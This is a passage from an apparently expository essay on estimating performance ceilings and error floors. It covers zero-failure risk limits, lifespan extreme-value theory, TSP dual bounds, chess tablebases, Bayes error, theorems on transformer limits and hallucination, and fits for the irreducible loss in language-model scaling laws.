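Unlike an upper limit on a maximum, this limit requires no assumption about the shape of a distribution, because each attempt has only two outcomes. But it does require independent attempts under constant conditions, and tests of AI systems can easily violate both requirements. If the 300 attempts are 30 repetitions of each of ten tasks, and the system always gets the same result on the same task, there are only ten independent trials and the limit rises to 26%. The 1% figure also applies only to the kind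 of attempt the testers made, not to stronger elicitation or a newer version of the model.

Even under constant conditions, treating the limit as an estimate is a mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose a product has 20 independent parts, each with no failures in 300 trials. Adding the parts' 1% limits gives a total failure rate of 20%. But a 95% limit calculated for the total is only about 1%, because a total of 20% would almost certainly have produced failures in the 6,000 trials.

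*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and proposes a Bayesian alternative. This starts with a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible rate was before the trials, and updates it on the results. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely at the start, the average estimate after 300 failures is 1/302, or 0.33%. Another common prior, also meant to be neutral, gives 0.17%. Because these priors give different estimates, the paper recommends putting real knowledge into the prior. This is good advice for a decision-maker weighing costs, but a certifier has to persuade people who may not share the prior, so it makes sense to also publish the number of trials and the upper limit.

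### Estimating the longest possible human life

The dispute over the maximum human lifespan shows how much a conclusion about a limit can depend on the assumed shape of a trend. In *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (2016), Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg examined the highest age at death reported each year in France, Japan, Britain and the United States. That age rose from the 1970s to the early 1990s and then levelled off. They put the limit at about 115 years, and the chance of anyone passing 125 in a given year at less than 1 in 10,000.

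The figure of 115 was the typical record age for a single year, not a maximum that nobody had passed. Jeanne Calment of France had died in 1997 at the age of 122. Critics also objected that the paper fitted separate trend lines before and after 1995 and chose that dividing point by looking at the same data.

Holger Rootzén and Dmitrii Zholud answered in *Human life is unlimited – but short* (2017) with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for rare events such as record floods. For a wide range of distributions, the amount x by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows one formula:

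P(excess greater than x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. There is a maximum only if ξ is negative, in which case the probability reaches zero at x = σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), which shrinks by the same proportion with every extra year and never reaches zero. If ξ is positive, the probability shrinks even more slowly.

Rootzén and Zholud found that people who have reached 110 have about a 47% chance of dying each year, with no sign that the risk rises with age. That corresponds to a ξ of zero and a σ of about 1.6 years. They concluded that human life has no finite limit, although they thought it unlikely that anyone in the countries they studied would live past 128 in the next 25 years. The two conclusions are compatible because, with a 53% chance of surviving each year, only about one in 2,000 people aged 110 will reach 122, and one in 92,000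 will reach 128.

However, the data cannot establish that there is no finite limit. Suppose we had exact ages at death for 500 people who passed 110, and our best estimate of ξ was −0.05. With σ at 1.6, the maximum would be 110 + 1.6/0.05, or 142 years. But the standard error of ξ would be about 0.04, giving a 95% interval from about −0.13 to +0.03. The lower end implies a maximum of about 122, and the upper end implies no maximum. Data can refute a ξ of exactly zero but never verify it, just as they can never verify that a coin is exactly fair.

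The assumption is more useful for estimating the probability of an event within a set period. If 300 people a year reach 110, a constant 47% yearly risk of death implies about a 2% chance that somebody passes 125 in a given year. That is over 200 times the upper bound given by Dong and colleagues, so a few decades of records could help to decide between the two estimates, though no number of decades could prove that human lifespan has no limit.

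Applying the same method to AI scores would be much riskier. The formula assumes the values come from a stable source, and Rootzén and Zholud limited their forecast to the present state of biotechnology. But AI developers change the training method and budget from one model to the next, often to break the previous record.

### Bounds that science accepts anyway

One could object that this reasoning would also rule out established scientific conclusions. Physicists accept that nothing travels faster than light, although no finite number of observations can verify it. *Deduction, Induction, and Statistical Inference* compares the textbook advice never to accept a null hypothesis, such as "this coin is fair", with refusing to conclude that a sequence will always be zeros, however many zeros have appeared, and calls this "inductive skepticism". Such a sceptic avoids mistakes but never gets an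 answer when the generalisation is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case where boldness works well. Particle physicists look for conservation laws, which explain why certain reactions never happen. One reliable method is to propose the laws that allow every reaction seen so far and forbid as many others as possible. On present evidence, the method's predictions exactly match those of the conservation laws physicists use.

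The reply is right that a bound can deserve belief without verification, but physicists have more evidence for the speed limit than the fact that nobody has broken it. Relativity explains why the limit exists, and many of the theory's other predictions have come true. Experimenters have also tested the limit where a rival theory predicts that it should fail. By Newton's laws, the electrons in the most powerful electron accelerators would have travelled hundreds of times faster than light, but they never reached its speed. Two years without improvement on a benchmark are much weaker evidence of a ceiling, because an unbounded process can also produce them.

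Physicists also distinguish between the law they believe and the limit they have measured. One conservation law implies that protons, which are in the nucleus of every atom, never decay. Since 1996, physicists have monitored tens of thousands of tonnes of water in Japan's Super-Kamiokande detector without a confirmed decay. By reasoning much like the rule of three, they report that the average lifetime is more than 10³⁴ years for one of the most closely studied types of decay, but they do not claim to have proved that protons last forever.

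## Proving a ceiling in advance

Mathematicians can sometimes prove a ceiling from the definition of the task alone, without any record of past results. No later result can overturn the proof unless it contains a mistake. Physicists, by contrast, have to test a limit such as the speed of light.

### Bounds from both sides

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The length of any known tour is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, and checking it takes only addition. To find out how much shorter a tour could be, we need a lower bound on the length of every tour, including those nobody has tried.

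One way to get a lower bound is to draw a circle around each city so that no two circles overlap. Every tour must enter each circle, reach the city at its centre and leave, so it travels at least twice the radius inside each circle. The length of any tour is therefore at least twice the sum of the radii. If four cities are at the corners of a square with 1 km sides, circles of radius 0.5 km just touch, and the bound is 4 × 2 × 0.5 = 4 km. The trip around the edge of the square is also 4 km, so it is the shortest possible tour.

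Finding the circles that give the highest bound is itself an optimization problem, called a *dual* of the original. The *duality gap* is the difference between the best solution found and the best bound proved. It certifies the most that the solution could still be improved, even if nobody knows the optimum.

The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page gives a stronger bound of this kind for tours of 1,904,711 towns and research bases around the world. The best known tour, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is 7,515,756 km long. A computer proof from June 2007 shows that no tour is shorter than 7,512,218 km, so Nagata's tour is at most 3,538 km, or about 0.047%, longer than the shortest possible tour.

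The history of the record would have been a poor substitute for this proof. The best tour became only 7.6 km shorter between October 2011 and June 2020, so an observer could easily have concluded that progress had ended. Two new tours, found four days apart in February 2021, then shortened it by another 14.6 km.

Since a record set in June 2003, researchers have shortened the tour by 2,670 km, and given the bound, at most 3,538 km more can be cut. They have therefore made at least 43% of the progress that was possible from that starting point. They may have made all of it, because the current tour could already be the shortest possible and the bound could be too low.

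Gaps are often much wider. The *kissing number* is the largest number of non-overlapping balls that can touch another ball of the same size. It is 12 in ordinary three-dimensional space. According to *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026), mathematicians know its exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

AI systems have recently raised the number of balls known to fit around a central ball in 11 dimensions. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* reports that the doctoral researcher Mikhail Ganzhinov found an arrangement of 592 balls, one fewer than the 593 that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had reached in May 2025. AI agents on EinsteinArena, a platform run by Together AI, have since reached 604. Anyone can check such an arrangement, and *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) explains that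 the platform publishes the checking program for each problem.

The proved ceiling has not moved in that time. *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) gives it as 868, and a comparison in *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (October 2026) relies on the same figure. The true answer could be anything from 604 to 868, which is 44% higher. The agents' 11 extra balls are an improvement, but nobody can say whether they are most of the improvement that was possible or a small part of it.

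AI can also help prove limits. *Climbing the SkyLadder* (Ganesh, 2026) reports that an AI agent improved a bound in the foundations of quantum mechanics, proving that a certain kind of set of directions in space must have at least 25 members. The previous bound was 24. The agent had to rule out every set of 24, and a bug in its search program could have made it miss one. Separate programs therefore checked that the search had covered all 1.7 million required cases, and the proof assistant Lean verified that the checking method was sound. Readers don't have to trust the agent's search, but they still have to trust Lean and the way Ganesh stated the problem.

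### Perfect play in chess endings

When few chess pieces remain, a computer can work out perfect play, the ceiling of the task, for every position by working backward from the end of the game. It first marks all the checkmates. It then marks a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. The resulting table, called an *endgame tablebase*, gives the correct outcome and the best moves for every position it covers.

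In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to score Leela Chess Zero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested an early, weak version of the program's neural network and a strong one, each with and without a search through 400 simulated continuations.

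| Ending | Positions | Weak network alone | Weak network with search | Strong network alone | Strong network with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |

In queen-versus-rook endings, the strong network with search made a mistake in 0.003% of positions, so no method can improve on it by more than that. The weak network with search did about as well as the strong network without it, so a score for "the program" means little unless the tester also states how much search it used. More search usually helped, but in one position the program preferred a move that gave up the win until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

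Other settings leave more room for improvement. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared two leading programs at the same nominal rating on endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Leela's network made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, and Stockfish's in 1.47% and 1.67%. In drawn positions with a bishop and knight against a single pawn, Stockfish's network made mistakes 7.5% of the time.

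These percentages give every position equal weight, so they are not error rates in play, where some positions turn up far more often than others. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess website Lichess, describes a new tablebase that covers only 1.3% of eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach.

Nobody can score a program in this way on the whole game. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight, and Lichess says that complete eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". John Tromp has estimated that chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions in total. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists checkers, awari and nine men's morris among the smaller games that researchers have solved. The University of Alberta group (2024), which ran both studies, says that nobody can estimate in general how close the best chess and Go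 programs are to perfect play, because no person or computer knows what perfect play is.

We can still show that a program is imperfect. Perfect play by both sides from a given position always leads to the same result, so if a program repeatedly plays itself from the opening position and the results vary, it must have made a mistake in at least one game. Identical results don't prove that it is perfect, because a program that draws every game against itself may be making mistakes that it fails to exploit.

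### The best possible classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs of animals and photographs of vehicles. Some inputs are ambiguous. If 80% of a set of identical blurry photographs are of animals, the best answer for them is "animal", which is wrong 20% of the time. The *Bayes error* is the error rate of a classifier that always gives the best answer. With two categories, it is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all inputs, where p is the probability that the input belongs to the first category.

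In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) turn this formula into an estimate that requires neither a trained model nor the inputs. They ask many people to label each image and use the share who choose the first category as p. If the shares for three images are 100%, 90% and 60%, the estimate is the average of 0%, 10% and 40%, or about 17%.

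The method gave an estimated Bayes error of 3.478% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing that had been divided into two groups. A standard neural network had an error of 3.852% on labels drawn from the same people who labelled the pictures for the estimate. If the estimate is right, a better network could remove only about a tenth of those errors.

In a second test, on a collection of small colour photographs called CIFAR-10, the best network had a lower error than the estimated minimum, which should be impossible. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had adapted too closely to the test images, but its error stayed below the estimate on a fresh set of photographs. The more likely cause was that the original labels came from image searches made before the photographs were shrunk, while the people who supplied the shares saw only the shrunken versions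 and were less sure. When the researchers scored the network on labels from those same people, its error matched or slightly exceeded the estimated minimum.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, examine how wrong the estimate can be. With too few labels per image, it is too low on average. With one label per image, each category's share of the labels is 0% or 100%, so the estimate is always zero. For CIFAR-10, which has about 50 labels per image, the earlier bound on the average shortfall was 55.7 percentage points, which is useless because the Bayes error for two categories cannot exceed 50%. Ushio and colleagues reduced the bound to 0.276 points, which is still more than five times the 0.05% error of the network in question.

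For a certifier, underestimating the Bayes error is safer than overestimating it, because an underestimate exaggerates how much improvement remains. Unsuitable labels, as on CIFAR-10, can make the estimate too high and lead to a false certificate that a system is near its best. Adjusting the labels so that they are right on average does not always fix this. Suppose half the images are of animals and every image is perfectly clear. If every label gives a 50% chance of an animal, the labels are right on average, but the estimated Bayes error is 50% when the true figure is zero. Ushio and colleagues prove that with isotonic calibration, a standard adjustment, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the data grow, provided the original labels rank the images in the correct order of probability.

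The Bayes error also depends on the classifier's input. Ishida and colleagues estimated it at between 6.8% and 9.6% for acceptance decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2023. They assumed that each decision was a random draw with a probability set by the reviewers' scores. Someone who also knew the decision-maker's habits might predict the decision better, just as a sharper photograph would lower the minimum error for images. The limit applies to all classifiers that use a particular kind of input, and a system with better inputs can go past it.

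### Theorems about language models

Several theorems are said to cap what language models can do. Nearly all these models are *transformers*, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new piece of text, or *token*. Within a layer, the model processes all positions in parallel, so a longer question adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that a transformer's parallelism restricts what it can compute in one pass. They assume that the transformer's size is fixed and that the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Suppose five cups stand in a row and the input is a list of swaps. If two classes of simple circuits differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no such transformer can give the final order of the cups in one pass for lists of every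 length. The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model will fail.

Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. The model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, which makes each step easy. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), by the same researchers, shows that with enough written steps, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A model that can run code could also track the cups with a short program. Declining to answer would avoid a mistake but would not solve the problem.

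Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They count any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination. Their proof starts with a list of language models, which can be infinite, and numbers the models and all the questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 says, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what models 1 and 2 say, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on the question with its own number and on every later question.

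The proof covers any computable system, including a model that writes out its reasoning or uses a calculator. But the "correct" answers are constructed to contradict the models, so the theorem doesn't show that a model must make mistakes in chemistry or law, or how often. It also depends on counting "I don't know" as a hallucination. If only false statements count, a program that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem also doesn't apply to a system with a tool that can look up the correct answers, since nobody could then choose those answers to contradict the system.

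In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum error rate from stronger assumptions. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people, and a model fresh from pretraining whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of how often a question will concern a fact the model has never seen, where it can only guess.

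Written reasoning is little use here, because nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday. A model could avoid false answers by looking the birthday up in a register or by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, pointing out that a system could answer from a database and a calculator and otherwise say "I don't know". They blame tests that give no credit for abstaining, which make guessing the best strategy. They suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a stated level of confidence. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one earns 1, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 75% sure. Abstaining can eliminate false answers without increasing the number of birthdays the model knows.

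In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that a transformer cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than it performs in one pass, or check somebody else's answer to such a task. The number of operations grows roughly as N² for an input of N tokens, and doesn't depend on how hard the question is. A small Llama model, for example, performs about 109 billion operations on any 17-token input. They doubt that reasoning models escape the problem, because each step has the same limit and the number of steps is too small for many complex tasks.

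The argument is sound for a single pass but, like the fixed-computation limit that Carlini discussed, it does not cap a whole answer written over many passes. It sets a limit only for a particular budget, and that limit rises as the developer allows more tokens. Counting operations also fails to rule out one of the argument's own examples, matrix multiplication, even for one pass. The usual way of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, but the matrices contain 2n² numbers, so N² grows as n⁴ if they are written out in the input.

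Another of their examples is the travelling-salesman problem, where they argue that an agent cannot verify that a route is the shortest because there are too many alternatives to check. A dual bound makes it unnecessary to check them one by one. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a tour of 9,152 places in Argentina as proved optimal, and an AI agent could run the kind of software used for that proof. No known method is guaranteed to work quickly on every map, so a limit may remain for the hardest cases, with or without a language model.

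### General bounds and tight bounds

The theorem of Xu and colleagues covers every computable system but gives no error rate for any real task. The finite-hardware argument, which showed that every computer has a best possible program, gives no error rate either. A tablebase gives the exact ceiling, but only for positions with a handful of pieces. The result of Kalai and colleagues is in between, since it gives a number, but only for one kind of fact and one stage of training.

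The same trade-off appears within the sphere-packing problem, which asks what share of space equal balls can fill. Mathematicians have proved the exact answer only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 8 and 24, as Empirical Health's *Sphere packing, AI, and mathematical beauty* explains. For high dimensions in general, the best bound had been about 2^(−0.599n) in n dimensions, while the densest packings known to exist fill roughly 2^(−n). The ratio between the two doubles about every 2.5 dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) improved the general bound. Murtagh's *OpenAI cracks the hidden math that keeps your texts from turning to gibberish* reports that this broke a barrier that had stood for 48 years.

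A proven ceiling can be tight when a task has an exact definition and a structure that mathematicians can exploit, as finding the shortest route through a set of cities does. Helping a novice make a weapon, or doing useful research in biology, has no such definition. For abilities like these, a certifier can prove only very loose ceilings, such as a test's maximum score of 100%, and has to estimate anything tighter from data.

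## Estimating the lowest reachable prediction error

Ordinary text has no exact definition either, so nobody has proved a useful floor for the pretraining loss of a language model. Researchers have instead estimated the floor by measuring how predictable text is, or by training many models and fitting a curve to their losses.

### The entropy of text

The floor, or irreducible loss, is the *entropy* of the text given its context. Only a predictor that knew the true probability of every possible continuation could reach it. Someone who predicts heads with 90% probability on a fair coin has an average loss of 1.74 bits per toss, of which 1 bit is entropy and 0.74 bits is a penalty for using the wrong probabilities. The penalty is never negative, so a model's average loss on new text is an upper limit on the entropy, apart from sampling error. It gives no lower limit, because nobody knows how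 much of the loss is penalty.

In his 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Claude Shannon had people predict text. A volunteer saw a passage up to some point and guessed the next letter until the guess was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. An identical twin who always guessed in the same order as the volunteer could rebuild the passage from those numbers, so the passage cannot contain more information than the numbers do. This gave Shannon an upper limit on the information per letter, and he derived a lower limit by assuming that people guess in the best possible order. With 100 letters of context, the limits were about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

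Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played the same game with four language models. At 100 characters of context, the models' average loss on web pages was within Shannon's limits. The loss was still falling slowly at 10,000 characters, although Shannon had thought that the entropy levelled off at around 100. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg had argued from Shannon's data that entropy falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of characters of context. Entropy would then fall tenfold between 100 and 10,000 characters and approach zero with unlimited context. The measured decline is much slower, but Scheibner and colleagues consider it consistent with an eventual floor of zero. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) puts the noise in such measurements at about ±0.02 bits per character for long contexts, which makes a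 slow decline hard to tell from a plateau.

English therefore has no single floor. Developers usually average the loss over every position in a fixed window of text, including the early positions where the model has little preceding text to use, so a longer window lowers the floor even for the same text. The floor also depends on the kind of text. Scheibner and colleagues found poems much less predictable than web pages or Wikipedia, and the loss on poems seemed to reach a real plateau. They could not tell whether this was due to poetry itself or to the models' training data.

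The floor also depends on the unit. Papers on scaling laws usually give the loss in *nats* per token. A nat is about 1.44 bits and is the unit that results from using the natural logarithm instead of the logarithm to base 2. Splitting the same text into longer tokens makes each token harder to predict, which raises the floor per token.

### Three attempts to fit the floor

The best-known early scaling laws included no minimum loss above zero. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when only model size limited performance, the loss followed L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights). Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. Taken literally, the formula gives a loss of 1 nat at 88 trillion parameters and half a nat at about 9,000 times that size. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss could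 not keep falling this way forever, but they saw no flattening in their data. They noticed that their formulas for computing power and for data would eventually contradict each other, and they suggested the loss at that point, about 1.7 nats per token, as a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula:

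L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, the third is the loss due to limited training, and E is what remains when N and D are both unlimited. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of natural text. They estimated E at 1.69 nats per token from more than 400 training runs.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this estimate. They did not have the original losses, so they recovered 245 of them from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They set aside five outliers, fitted the same formula and got an E of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. One of the original paper's lead authors then explained the discrepancy. The fitting software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and the smaller numbers made it stop before reaching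 the best fit. The original paper had also rounded its exponents, which made the published formula fit even worse.

The two fits give different results for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the refit, the size term is 482.01 ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478, or 482.01 ÷ 5,915, which is 0.081. The data term is 2,085.43 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658, or 2,085.43 ÷ 27,737, which is 0.075. The table compares these values with those from the original fit, using the rounded and the unrounded parameters.

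| Nats per token | Original, rounded | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Removable loss (both terms) | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |

(Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Better training and larger models could still remove about 0.25 nats under the published formula, but only 0.16 under the refit. Rounding accounts for 0.02 of the difference. Almost all of the rest comes from the data term, since the two fits give nearly the same effect of model size. Computing power is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer increases both by the same factor, halving the removable loss takes about 50 times as much computing power under the refit and about 95 times under the unrounded original.

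The two fits also predict different losses for Chinchilla itself. If its measured loss were 1.97, as the refit predicts, it would be 0.28 nats above the original fit's floor and 0.16 above the refit's.

### Why the floor is hard to pin down

Bryant and Liu (2026) explain in *Practical Scaling Laws* that estimating each part of such a formula requires a different kind of training run. Researchers measure how loss depends on model size by varying the size while data and training are plentiful, and how it depends on the amount of training by varying that while the model is large and data are plentiful. They can estimate E only from runs in which the model, the data and the amount of training are all large. Those runs are the most expensive, so researchers have the fewest of them.

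Without such runs, a formula with a lower floor and a smaller exponent can fit the data about as well as the true law. Suppose the true law is L = 1.80 + 1/C^0.2, where C is computing power in some convenient unit. The formula L = 1.70 + 1.09/C^0.168 has a floor 0.10 lower but approaches it more slowly.

| Computing power C | Loss with a floor of 1.80 | Loss with a floor of 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.79 |
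| 10 | 2.43 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 2.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.86 | 1.81 |
| Unlimited | 1.80 | 1.70 |

Over the first thousandfold increase in computing power, the two curves differ by at most about 0.01 nats. In one public collection, Bryant and Liu found a median spread of 0.027 nats between repeats of the same run. A researcher with a few dozen runs between C = 1 and C = 1,000 could easily choose the wrong curve. Runs closer to the floor help less than one might hope, because the part of the loss that still varies there is small and noise can obscure it.

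Bryant and Liu propose a longer formula that adds a term for overfitting, the loss that results when a large model has too few distinct examples to learn from. The formula also caps the loss at that of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. When they fitted it to public collections of training runs, the estimates of E were very uncertain.

| Training text | Runs or averaged groups of runs | Largest model (parameters) | Estimate of E | 95% interval |
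|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinchilla data, as recovered from the chart | 245 | 16 billion | 1.46 | 0.42 to 1.88 |
| C4 web pages, often repeated in training | 232 | 8.7 billion | 2.11 | 1.90 to 2.29 |
| RefinedWeb web pages, first collection | 35 | 6.9 billion | 2.06 | 1.04 to 2.13 |
| RefinedWeb web pages, second collection | 238 | 0.9 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 to 2.17 |

The last two collections use text from the same source, but the first gives a floor of 2.06 nats and the second gives zero. The slight difference in their token lengths cannot explain the disagreement, because changing the unit would leave a floor of zero unchanged. The second collection contains only small models, none of which came near a floor.

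Estimates of the lowest reachable loss from the Chinchilla data depend heavily on the formula used. Besiroglu and colleagues' standard error of 0.03 implies a 95% interval of about 1.76 to 1.88 for the constant that represents this loss, but only if their three-term formula is right. In Bryant and Liu's formula, one term falls so slowly with the amount of data that it can stand in for part of the constant, and the interval widens to 0.42 to 1.88. For a model with a loss of 1.97, the removable loss could then be anywhere from 0.09 to 1.55 nats.

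The longer formula is still better at forecasting. Bryant and Liu set aside about a tenth of the runs, those that had used the most computing power, and fitted each formula to the rest. On the Chinchilla data, their formula predicted the losses of the excluded runs with a typical error of 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the three-term formula. So a researcher may be able to predict the next model's loss to within 1% and still have very little idea what the lowest reachable loss is.

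If a theory fixed the exponents in advance, E would be easier to estimate, because a smaller exponent could no longer offset a lower E in the fit. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent, which describes how fast loss falls with more data, from two measurable properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how quickly entropy falls with longer context. The predictions closely matched results from small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The theory does not yet cover model size.

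### Curves that change slope

So far we have assumed that one smooth trend continues to the end. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula in 2023, the *broken neural scaling law*, which lets the slope change along the way. With one break it is

L = E + B × r^(−p) × [1 + (r/s)^(1/f)]^(−qf)

where r is the resource, such as data or computing power. When r is far below s, the bracket is close to 1 and the removable loss falls as r^(−p). When r is far above s, it falls as r^(−p−q). The break is therefore at s, q gives the change in slope, and f controls how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another bracket and three more parameters.

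A break in a loss curve can be mistaken for a floor. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, generated ten artificial losses with 2% noise from a curve that has no floor and falls as C^(−0.47) before a break and as C^(−0.33) after it. They then fitted the usual formula, a constant plus one power law. At 300 times the largest C in the data, the true curve gives a loss of about 0.045, but every fit whose error was within 1% of the lowest predicts a loss between 0.12 and 0.24. The predictions are too high because the constant, which represents the floor, compensated for the change in slope.

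Conversely, a curve that seems to have levelled off can start falling again. As a model grows, its error on new data sometimes falls, rises to a peak and then falls a second time. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews this pattern, which is usually called double descent. Someone who stopped at the first low point would overestimate the lowest reachable error.

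Breaks in the scaling curve, and plateaus above the lowest reachable error, also occur outside language. Gernandt, Roschkowski and Cherifi (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, trained thousands of networks to predict the motion of physical systems, such as a chain of springs or a ball held up by a magnet. Some of the results fit only the formula that allows for breaks. Making the networks larger often stopped helping at quite small sizes. But the simulated spring and magnet data contained no noise, so a perfect model would have had zero error, and the plateau there came from the data or the training, not the task. Continuing to train for an unexpectedly long time could still reduce the error.

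In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with networks that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. The fitted floor changed with the network's design, the method of choosing training examples and the test set, and in some cases the fit wrongly put it at nearly zero. Keane and colleagues kept each network at a fixed size and varied only the data, so their floors include any error due to that size. In the terms used for chess, such a fitted floor describes a method and a budget, and the floor of the task may be much lower.

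No formula can rule out a break beyond the largest run, because it would have left no trace in the data.

### How to make a careful estimate

A careful estimate of the lowest reachable error starts by specifying the text, the tokens, the window length, the model design and the training recipe. It also helps to repeat a few runs to measure the noise.

The next step is to fit several formulas, including one with no floor and one with a break, to all but the largest runs, then check which formulas predict the runs left out. Leaving out the largest runs is better than leaving out a random selection because the aim is to extrapolate. A more flexible formula does not always predict better. In Bryant and Liu's test, a broken scaling law with two breaks had a typical error of 6.7% on the largest Chinchilla runs, almost three times that of the simple formula. This may be because they combined model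 size and data into a single number, as is usual with this law.

For each formula that passes, the estimator refits it to all the runs and looks for every set of parameters that fits almost as well as the best. Standard software reports only one set. Mlodozeniec and Frei's algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates a lower bound on the fitting error in each box, and discards any box whose bound is too high for it to contain a good enough fit. Like the lower bound on the length of a tour, this bound covers the options that nobody has tried. On four real collections of training runs, they looked for fits at least as good as the one the standard procedure had returned. At 300 times the largest computing budget in the data, the extreme fits' estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The true range may be wider,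 because the guaranteed search required too much computation for a formula with five parameters, so they had to use an ordinary search that may have missed more extreme fits.

Anyone making the estimate also needs to know how much it depends on which runs happened to be in the collection. The usual method, the *bootstrap*, draws a new collection at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and fits the formula again, hundreds or thousands of times. Each fit has to start afresh. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with the computing budget. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data independently and got an interval more than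 40 times as wide. The narrow interval reappeared when the bootstrap used a common shortcut, starting every fit from the solution already found.

Finally, the estimator reports an interval for E that covers the estimates from all the formulas not yet ruled out. The upper end should not exceed the lowest loss measured on the same text under the same conditions, allowing for sampling error. The lower end matters more to a certifier who wants to say that a model is close to its best, because it determines how much improvement might remain. For the Chinchilla data, an interval from about 0.4 to 1.9 nats summarizes the evidence better than either 1.69 or 1.82. Even this interval assumes that one of the formulas holds far beyond the data. The largest runs can test forecasts a modest distance beyond the data, but they cannot test the value of E.

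### What the floor would not tell us about abilities

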